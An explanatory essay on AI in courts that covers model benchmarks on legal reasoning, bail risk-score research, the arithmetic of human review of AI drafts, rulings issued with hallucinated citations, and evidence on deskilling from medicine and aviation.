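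Norton says she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. That suggests hearings affect rulings, but not that they always improve them. Psychologists have found that judges are prone to anchoring and hindsight bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists a person's demeanour among the striking but weakly informative cues that can mislead a judge. So a comparison that included live witnesses might favour the judge because she can ask questions, or the software because it can't see whether a witness looks nervous.

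Klerman and Spamann's test used a run-of-the-mill accident, and a test with one clear answer almost has to leave out disputes that nobody has seen before. Random sampling would reliably include such cases only if the test set were large. If one case in 200 involves a truly novel question, a random set of 100 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none (0.995¹⁰⁰). A model could then score 100% without being tested on the kind of case that supporters of human override worry about most.

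### Tests of newer models

Tests from before 2026 are now mostly of historical interest. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models got 72% of the facts right on average but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The examiners said one draft judgment would have been "disqualified outright" and warned that such text looks legitimate until read carefully. When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners', so high marks from one AI system for another are poor evidence unless experts have checked the grading.

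The more recent *JusticeAxis* (2026), which includes results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tests whether models apply rules too rigidly or use discretion without a legal basis. Gemini 3.8 Flash was correct on about 83% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%, but the margins of error are around 7 percentage points, so their order could easily change. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were closest to rigid rule-following in 12% of cases and to unfounded discretion in 4%. That fits Posner and Saran's description of AI as a strict rule-follower, but Gemini's errors were split more evenly, at 5% and 4%.

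Smaller models that anyone can download had the opposite problem, unfounded discretion. Qwen3.8-27B was correct on 48% of cases, and 30% of its answers were closest to unfounded discretion. When the researchers let it search for law, its accuracy rose to 68% and the unfounded answers fell below 2%, but rigid answers rose from 15% to 18%. A court could therefore use a better search tool to reduce unfounded answers, but it would still have to deal with rigid ones.

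The deposit dispute may depend on whether the landlord acted reasonably, and language models are fairly good at predicting what people consider reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about reasonableness. The models' typical answers were usually within the range of human answers, but on many questions the models' answers varied far less. If people's views on a fair time to return a deposit ranged from one week to six, with three weeks in the middle, a model that always answered about three weeks would match the average but hide the disagreement. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) notes that courts use the same standard for contracts, accidents and criminal cases, so a court relying on one model would lose that variety of views in many areas of law.

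Experts often like AI's legal writing when they don't know AI wrote it. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US professors wrote questions for contract-law students, answered them and made 2,918 comparisons of anonymous answers. They preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of human answers. Explaining contract law to a student is easier than deciding a case, because the issue is already stated in the student's question.

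### Precedents the software never finds

None of these tests measures how often AI misses a precedent that should have changed the result. Nobody appears to have published this rate for current models, though it may be the figure a court most needs.

Researchers have concentrated on false citations, which a checker can find by looking each one up. To find omissions, the checker needs a complete list of the relevant precedents. Suppose ten earlier decisions bear on the 21-day rule and the software cites eight of them, describing each accurately. Every citation would pass inspection, but if one of the missing two held that a landlord must use any new address he knows about, the tenant would lose a case she should have won.

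Rodriguez, citing the 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools, says that such tools have difficulty with the hierarchy of legal authority. A tool might find the decision about new addresses but give it no more weight than a contrary ruling from a lower court. Current tools may handle this better.

A court could compare AI tools with judges fairly by using old cases from its own archives in which an appeal court reversed a ruling because the judge had overlooked a binding precedent. It could give the original papers to several AI tools and to judges who don't know the history, and check whether each finds the precedent. The judges would miss some too, and the court would learn whether they miss the same ones as the AI tools.

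### Predicting who will come back

Bail decisions are easier to check than most rulings. Many American courts give the judge a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on the tools that produce these scores. Most of the tools are much simpler than a language model. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for instance, adds up points for nine factors.

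Accuracy alone can mislead. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court than to a randomly chosen person who comes back.

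Suppose a tool scores five defendants. The two who later missed court had scores of 7 and 4, and the three who returned had scores of 6, 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who returned. The 7 is higher than all three scores in the group that returned, and the 4 is higher only than the 2, so the tool ranks four of the six pairs correctly. Its AUC is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

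A 2021 systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool misranks more than a quarter of pairs in which one defendant had the predicted outcome and the other did not. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates, because doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies report calibration. Without those figures, people could hardly enforce Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

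### The people nobody released

A fair comparison between a tool and a judge requires knowing how the people the judge jailed would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. A tool would also have released 60, including 45 of the people the judge released, and seven of those 45 missed court. The judge jailed the other 15 people the tool would have released, so the court's records don't show how many of them would have missed court. The tool would have done better than the judge if that number were below five, and worse if it were above five.

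One shortcut is to assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same record. But the judge may have jailed them for something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, or released others because they showed remorse. If those details predict behaviour, the shortcut makes the tool look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly solved the problem of not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They studied bail decisions in a place where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and where cases were assigned to judges at random. Random assignment means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If a strict judge jails half of her defendants and a lenient one jails a fifth, the extra people the lenient judge releases show how a large share of those the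 strict judge jails might have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved.

In simulations, letting an algorithm choose whom to release could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing those with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones.

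A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. It presumably learned their general approach without their inconsistencies from one day or case to the next.

Later studies are less favourable to algorithms. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they make such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing them everywhere did so depended on how one weighs crime against jailing. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations were worse than the decisions of judges working alone, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

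The results may differ partly because the studies tested different tools. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model for their study, while the PSA is a points system that courts already use. Evidence that one algorithm outperforms judges therefore doesn't show that the tool a court uses will too.

Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority of judges predicted better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges or with aggravating circumstances in their files, details the algorithm did not have. Less successful judges had the same files but tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of whether someone will return to court. The study covered only 62 judges, so the pattern is tentative.

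## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

When a person can override a court's AI tool, the accuracy of the rulings depends on the reviewer as well as the tool. The reviewer may accept a wrong output, such as a draft ruling that overlooks a text message in the evidence, or may replace a correct output with a wrong one. Replacing correct rulings can do just as much damage as missing errors, although most worries about human review concern missed errors.

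### The break-even rule

Suppose the software gets a share e of rulings wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct rulings. Her review then corrects d × e of all rulings and makes f × (1 − e) of them wrong, so the court becomes more accurate only if the first share is larger than the second.

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more rulings than she makes wrong, which is a strict test. Suppose software gets 40 of 1,000 rulings wrong and a reviewer corrects half of them. If she also makes 20 of the 960 right rulings wrong, or about 2.1%, the total number of errors stays the same. If better software gets only 10 rulings wrong, the same reviewer corrects five, and making five of the 990 right rulings wrong, or about 0.5%, cancels the benefit.

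More accurate AI makes useful review harder, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct rulings that she might wrongly change. She will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people tend to stop paying attention to a machine that is usually right. If the AI got 1% of rulings wrong and she caught 20% of those errors, her review would reduce the total number of errors only if she wrongly changed fewer than about 0.2% of the correct rulings.

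Suppose instead that the reviewer decides every case without consulting the software, choosing between two possible results and getting 10% of cases wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, d is 90% and f is 10%, and her review helps only if the software's error rate is above 10%, meaning that she is more accurate than the software. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only if she limits her overrides to rulings she has good reason to doubt.

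The rule counts only results and gives all mistakes equal weight. A ruling for the right party counts as correct even if it relies on an invented precedent, although such a ruling could mislead later courts.

### What judges do with risk scores

Most field evidence on how judges use advice from software comes from bail and sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override the scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on them too much. They also cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

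The first randomised trial in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points-based score described earlier, with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

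When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it in 75.5% of cases. That looks like deference, but the decision also matched the unseen recommendation in 69.9% of the other cases. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time, which is the trial's figure for cases without it.)

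Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of the decisions. Randomly choosing which cases come with a score gets around the selective labels problem described earlier, because the two groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime or miss court if released. If the judge releases fewer of those people in one group and just as many of the other defendants, the decisions in that group must be more accurate.

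This is only weak evidence that judges are vigilant. Since the PSA's decisions were worse than the judge's, the judge had good reason to disregard it. A more accurate tool would be a harder test, because the judge would have to identify its few mistakes.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia responded to risk scores when sentencing but departed from them in systematic ways. As a result, the risk assessment tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all helped predict whether the judge would depart from the tool's advice, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

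Some of these departures may not be mistakes. Judges may also consider retribution and deterrence in sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that judges had aims the tool ignored. But none of those aims justifies a longer sentence because of race. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, whereas one would expect them to use the scores more if automation bias grew with familiarity.

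### Judges who override well

Bail decisions are a better test of human overrides because the law usually gives judges a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Each judge sees two risk scores, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges.

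A lenient judge will override many recommendations to detain even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. Because both groups were the same size, any difference would reflect whom the judge chose to release.

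On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so under the break-even rule they spoiled more decisions than they corrected. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm, which shows that some judges can improve accuracy by overriding it.

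A court can't find the good reviewers by counting overrides, because Angelova and colleagues found that strong and weak judges overrode at similar rates and for similar defendants. Experience and political affiliation didn't distinguish them either, though the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

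The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After a case involving someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores. This had no detectable effect on misconduct.

Watching judges more closely may not help them catch errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges were presumably trying to avoid bad publicity.

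A recommendation can also protect a judge who makes a lenient decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that judges changed their decisions even though the risk predictions had not changed. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime.

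Her result is compatible with the modest average effects in the review, because most cases are not borderline. But judges seem most likely to go along with a second opinion in borderline cases, where one would be most useful.

### From a score to a finished draft

Rejecting a draft ruling takes more work than rejecting a risk score, because the judge has to take apart the draft's findings and write new reasons instead of choosing the other option on a form. If the burden of disagreeing matters, as Albright suggests, judges are likely to accept drafts more readily than scores. The evidence from bail may therefore understate how often they would accept a language model's mistakes.

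A first answer can influence judges' decisions. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and the framing of a question affected their decisions. The company sells AI tools to courts, but this finding doesn't serve its commercial interest, and independent research points the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list, among other studies, an experiment on irrelevant anchors in criminal sentencing and an analysis of human calculation errors under sentencing guidelines. The analysis of errors is especially relevant because it suggests that even a miscalculated figure can pull a sentence towards it.

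Judges may also rely on a human recommendation more than they realise. In a 1975 study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but their decisions depended almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. A judge who relied as heavily on drafting software could sincerely believe she was exercising her own judgment.

Language models also write well enough that their mistakes are easy to miss. In the Polish exam described earlier, the AI-written rulings at first misled even the examiners. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that the rulings, when read closely, cited statutes that didn't exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The examiners knew they were marking an exam, but a judge with several other drafts to approve might not read closely enough to find such errors.

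The software's confidence is a poor guide to which drafts need a closer look. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI was confidently wrong on 31.7% of them, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, on 6.7%. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment, and a judge who learned the old rule might easily make the same mistake.

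People can know that AI errors are dangerous without knowing how to check for them. John and colleagues also surveyed law students, and 81.6% said they knew that submitting hallucinated cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings. But 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

A more direct experiment would give one group of judges AI drafts, some correct and some with planted errors, while another group decided the same files without drafts. Researchers could measure how often the judges caught errors (d) and how often they wrongly changed correct rulings (f). Mehmood and colleagues didn't do this in their trial of JudgeGPT, so d and f are largely unknown for drafted rulings.

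### Rulings issued with false law

Some reviewers have missed errors. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes in them, and both later confirmed that someone in their chambers had used AI.

The New Jersey ruling concerned a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to the judge. According to the defendants' lawyers, the ruling said the defendants had made statements they never made, attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of other cases. The lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the ruling came out.

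The judge, Julien Neals (2025), replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. His chambers already had something close to a human-only rule, a ban on using generative AI to research or draft rulings, but he had only announced it orally. The policy is now in writing, and it doesn't cover ordinary research tools with built-in AI, which he considers unavoidable.

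Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, then replaced it three days later. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the court file. He maintained that the errors in the first order didn't affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

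Both judges said the published text was an early draft that had skipped the usual several levels of review, including a citation check. If so, these cases show that a busy office can publish a binding order without careful review, not that careful reviewers miss AI errors. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft himself.

The rulings are also harder to study now because both judges removed them from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley had asked them to put the originals back on the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A clearly marked copy would warn later readers about the errors and let researchers study them.

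It is less clear whether the judge used AI for the Quebec judgment that prompted that province's courts to speed up their guidelines. The invented cases that La Presse reported in it strongly suggest AI use, but they could have come from an assistant or a lawyer's brief.

### The dog custody case

*Campos v. Munoz*, decided by a California appeal court in March 2026, shows how this can happen. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted to share custody of a dog with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's lawyer, a cousin who worked for free, relied on a supposed California Supreme Court decision called *Marriage of Twigg*. Munoz said a friend had sent her a Reddit article by a blogger who called it a "watershed" case. Anyone who looked up the citation would have found a criminal case, according to the opinion reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*.

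Torres's lawyer didn't challenge *Twigg*. After the hearing, the court commissioner acting as judge ruled against Torres and asked Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included *Twigg* and another false citation, and the commissioner approved the order. Torres's side noticed the problem only on appeal. Munoz's lawyer then insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a date and further citations for it, all false.

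When the appeal court demanded an explanation, she conceded that those extra details might have come from AI tools, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The blogger's source for the case is unclear, and nobody has shown that the commissioner used AI. The order may therefore have been a human-only ruling that relied on invented law. If so, a human-only mandate that bound only the court would not have prevented it.

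Munoz's lawyer said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's record. In *Citation Laundering*, James Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another California appeal court, uses the title phrase for the way false cases gain authority by passing through real legal documents.

The same habit can make several layers of review much weaker than they look. Suppose three people each catch a false citation half the time when they check it themselves. The citation gets past them one time in eight if all three check, but half the time if the second and third assume the first has checked.

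The appeal court agreed that the order relied on false cases but upheld it, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and never objected. It fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 and reported her to the state bar. Eight days later it added a footnote on California's standard for judges who use generative AI. As written, the standard applies only when judges or their staff use AI, but the court said it was equally important for those who don't use AI to verify citations in orders that lawyers submit.

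### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. People usually can't do the job these laws assign them, he says, but the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake rather than on those who chose the tool.

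Green's own laboratory work is consistent with the first part of this argument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation did better than those who didn't, but still much worse than the algorithm alone. The participants were not judges, but the result resembles what Angelova and colleagues found when they studied judges.

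The federal incidents only partly fit his argument about blame. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight", and both judges took action against the person who had used AI. But neither court had chosen these tools on the basis of promised human review, and in New Jersey the intern had broken the rules. His argument would better fit a court that bought drafting software, assured the public that judges would review every draft, and never measured whether the judges caught its errors.

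Green would require an agency to justify using the tool and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then seek public approval before adopting it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let software decide alone. His requirements seem reasonable for a court, which can test its judges on old files before any litigant is affected. They would be hard to meet today because there is so little evidence on drafted rulings.

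### Making review work better

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Scott Schlegel recommends that judges read the record, hear the arguments and work through the hard questions before they turn to AI, so that it doesn't shape their analysis. He suggests that judges start by using AI on issues they already know the answer to, to see where it performs poorly.

A judge who decides first also learns which cases need another look. Suppose that a judge gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong, the software gets 4% wrong, their mistakes are unrelated, and each case has two possible results. They will disagree in 132 cases, with the software right in 96 and the judge right in 36. If she reconsiders those 132 and decides 80% of them correctly, about 26 will still be wrong. With the four cases that both got wrong, the total is about 30 wrong rulings, compared with 40 for the software alone and 100 for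 the judge alone.

This works only if she is humble enough to admit when her first answer was wrong. If she resolved fewer than 96 of the disagreements correctly, the court would do better to adopt the software's answer every time. People may be as reluctant to abandon their own first answer as to reject a machine's. Because she has decided all 1,000 cases herself, AI saves her time only on the writing. A court that wants to save more time will be tempted to show her the draft first.

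Another safeguard is to make it harder to overturn a ruling. In the earlier example of 400 housing refusals, a reviewer corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 19. If a second, equally able reviewer had to agree before any refusal was reversed, without knowing what the first had decided, the two would correct about 11 mistakes and introduce about one. Only 34 files would need the second review, so it would add little work. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

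Citations need a separate check, because a person absorbed in the argument may not look up each case. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases should eliminate invented ones. If someone reads the printouts, it also makes it easier to notice when a real case doesn't support the point.

Software can't yet replace that reading. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which AI models looked for errors planted in legal briefs. The model that found the most caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The models reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but were unreliable at finding wrong page references and misdescribed cases. A hurried human reviewer has much the same weakness, because it takes seconds to confirm that a case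 exists but much longer to learn what it decided.

To find out whether human review catches errors, a court has to audit its reviewers as well as its software. Ordinary files are inefficient for testing reviewers when the software makes few errors. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 drafts contains only about five errors, too few to tell whether a reviewer catches 40% or 80% of them. Planting known errors in copies of old files would give an answer much sooner. The test also needs plenty of correct drafts, because otherwise reviewers who find fault with everything would score well.

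Reviewers also need time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in research on automation bias, workload affects how people respond to automated advice. In the invented court with 20 judges, each judge issues six rulings in a seven-hour day without AI (one every 70 minutes) and ten with it (one every 42 minutes). If checking a draft properly takes 55 minutes, a judge can issue between seven and eight rulings a day, and the gain in output falls from two-thirds to about a quarter. A court that plans for ten rulings a day per judge can then meet that target only if its judges don't check drafts properly.

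## Whether judges stay able to decide without AI

Judges can spot mistakes in an AI draft partly because they learned to decide cases without AI. A court depends on the same ability if it loses its software for three weeks. Judges who rely on AI for this work could lose the ability through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Deskilling could weaken both human override and human fallback, and a court might not notice until it needed them.

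### How the ability could disappear

Judges who use AI may get less practice. One of the UK judges in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* feared that people would rely on AI output about the source documents and stop reading the documents. Someone who browses the case papers sometimes notices something that doesn't fit and that she would never have thought to ask about. A judge would probably find the text message on page 14 in the deposit dispute this way. *Inside the growing judgement gap*, an opinion piece in Solicitors Journal, claims that the more people rely on AI output, the less able they become to tell when it is wrong. If that is right, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors each year they use the software.

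Newcomers may never learn the skills. Another UK judge worried about "really quite junior judges" who use AI to generate model answers and so never practise the skills they need to criticise those answers. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook describes the same problem in law firms. A partner who gets a first draft from AI instead of a junior lawyer can still edit it well, having written and edited hundreds of documents before AI existed. A junior lawyer who only checks the AI's draft may not learn to edit. Most judges in common-law countries practise law first, usually for many years, so a gap in training that starts now might not affect rulings until the 2040s.

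Fewer good lawyers may want to become judges, too. One UK judge said that people usually take a large pay cut to join the High Court, and that they would stop joining if the work became less enjoyable.

Courts can also lose training for reasons unrelated to AI. For over a decade, Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeal judge, helped teach new trial judges how to decide a case when neither statutes nor precedents provide a ready answer. Gilbert (2026) recalls in *'The horror! The horror!'* that new management then dropped the course. Judges who use AI arguably need such a course more, since the software may well miss a novel dispute.

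Courts can lose staff positions and paper procedures faster than judges lose their skills. A court that stops hiring research attorneys has nobody to do their work in an outage, even if its judges remain capable. When hackers forced the Kansas courts back to paper, some lawyers had never filed on paper before.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling through AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared those unaided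 examinations with ones from the three months before the clinics had the AI.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

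But the clinics' workload changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier schedule may have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

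Some of the detailed results are also reasons for caution. The clinics with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest drops, as would happen if luck had contributed to the earlier figures. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) concludes that evidence of this kind can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Polish researchers themselves described their study as a source of hypotheses, in a reply printed with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

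A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

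This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Their figures are averages over the whole last phase, so performance could also have been poor at first and then recovered.

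A court outage would be more like the Polish study than the Norwegian one, because judges would have used AI the day before and would have to decide urgent cases that morning, with no time to get back into practice. If the court stopped trusting its software for a year, the Norwegian result would be the better guide.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers have found that some of their skills last longer than others. In a 1971 experiment, people trained to fly on instruments stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, working out where the plane was and recognising when something was wrong.

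In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) retell that experiment and look for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all of it off, but the group's handling of the plane was mostly intact.

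The pilots did worse when they had to do the thinking that automation usually does for them. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew the plane tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that the skills may last if pilots keep actively following the automation. But they had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so their study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined.

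Handling skills may also decline. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. The study's subtitle names automation as the cause. However, long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so they would get less practice at landing even without automation.

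Aviation regulators responded to the early research with rules on recent practice. As Casner and colleagues describe the US rules, a pilot without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments only if the gap is six months or less. US airlines must also train their pilots in manual flying and in managing automated systems, but the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) detailed guidance on this training isn't binding. The FAA circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) says each pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the plane manually and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. Inside Science reported that Casner's team recommends extra practice in the air or in simulators.

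### How far this carries over to judges

None of this evidence measures a loss of judicial skill, and no published study appears to do so. The judges' focus-group comments are forecasts, and Gilbert's column is a complaint. Courts therefore have to reason from other professions, none of which closely resembles judging.

The colonoscopy studies are about noticing something small in a large amount of material, which is much more like searching exhibits for a text message than deciding whether a landlord acted reasonably. The pilots' thinking tasks are closer to judging because they involve keeping track of a complicated situation and recognising that something is wrong. If judges are like pilots, they will still run hearings and write orders competently while they get worse at noticing that a case is unusual, so they would be slow to see that they had lost any ability.

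Sánchez describes one randomised trial of reasoning with a language model, in which doctors worked through written medical cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore gained little from a model that did much better than they did. The trial did not test whether using the model made doctors reason worse later, which is what a court would need to know.

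A court could test whether its judges can still decide cases without AI, and the test would take fairly little of their time. Each judge could decide ten old files without help before the court introduces the software, then ten similar files six months later with the software switched off. If some judges had not yet received the software, the court could check whether their scores had changed too. With 20 judges each deciding six files a day, the two rounds would take about 67 working days in total, or a little over three days per judge.

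### Reserving a tenth of the cases

A court that does not want to wait for evidence could require human-only rulings in a fixed share of cases rather than all of them. Judges would stay in practice, and the court could compare those rulings with the AI-assisted ones. The rule would be as hard to enforce as a wider ban on AI, although the court could turn off its own tools for the reserved cases.

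In the invented court with 20 judges, each judge can issue ten rulings a day with AI or six without. If a tenth of the cases are human-only, the average ruling takes 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 ÷ 6, or about 0.107 of a day. Each judge then issues about 9.4 rulings a day, 6.25% fewer than if every case used AI. The court decides 187.5 cases a day instead of 200, but every judge decides nearly one case a day without AI.

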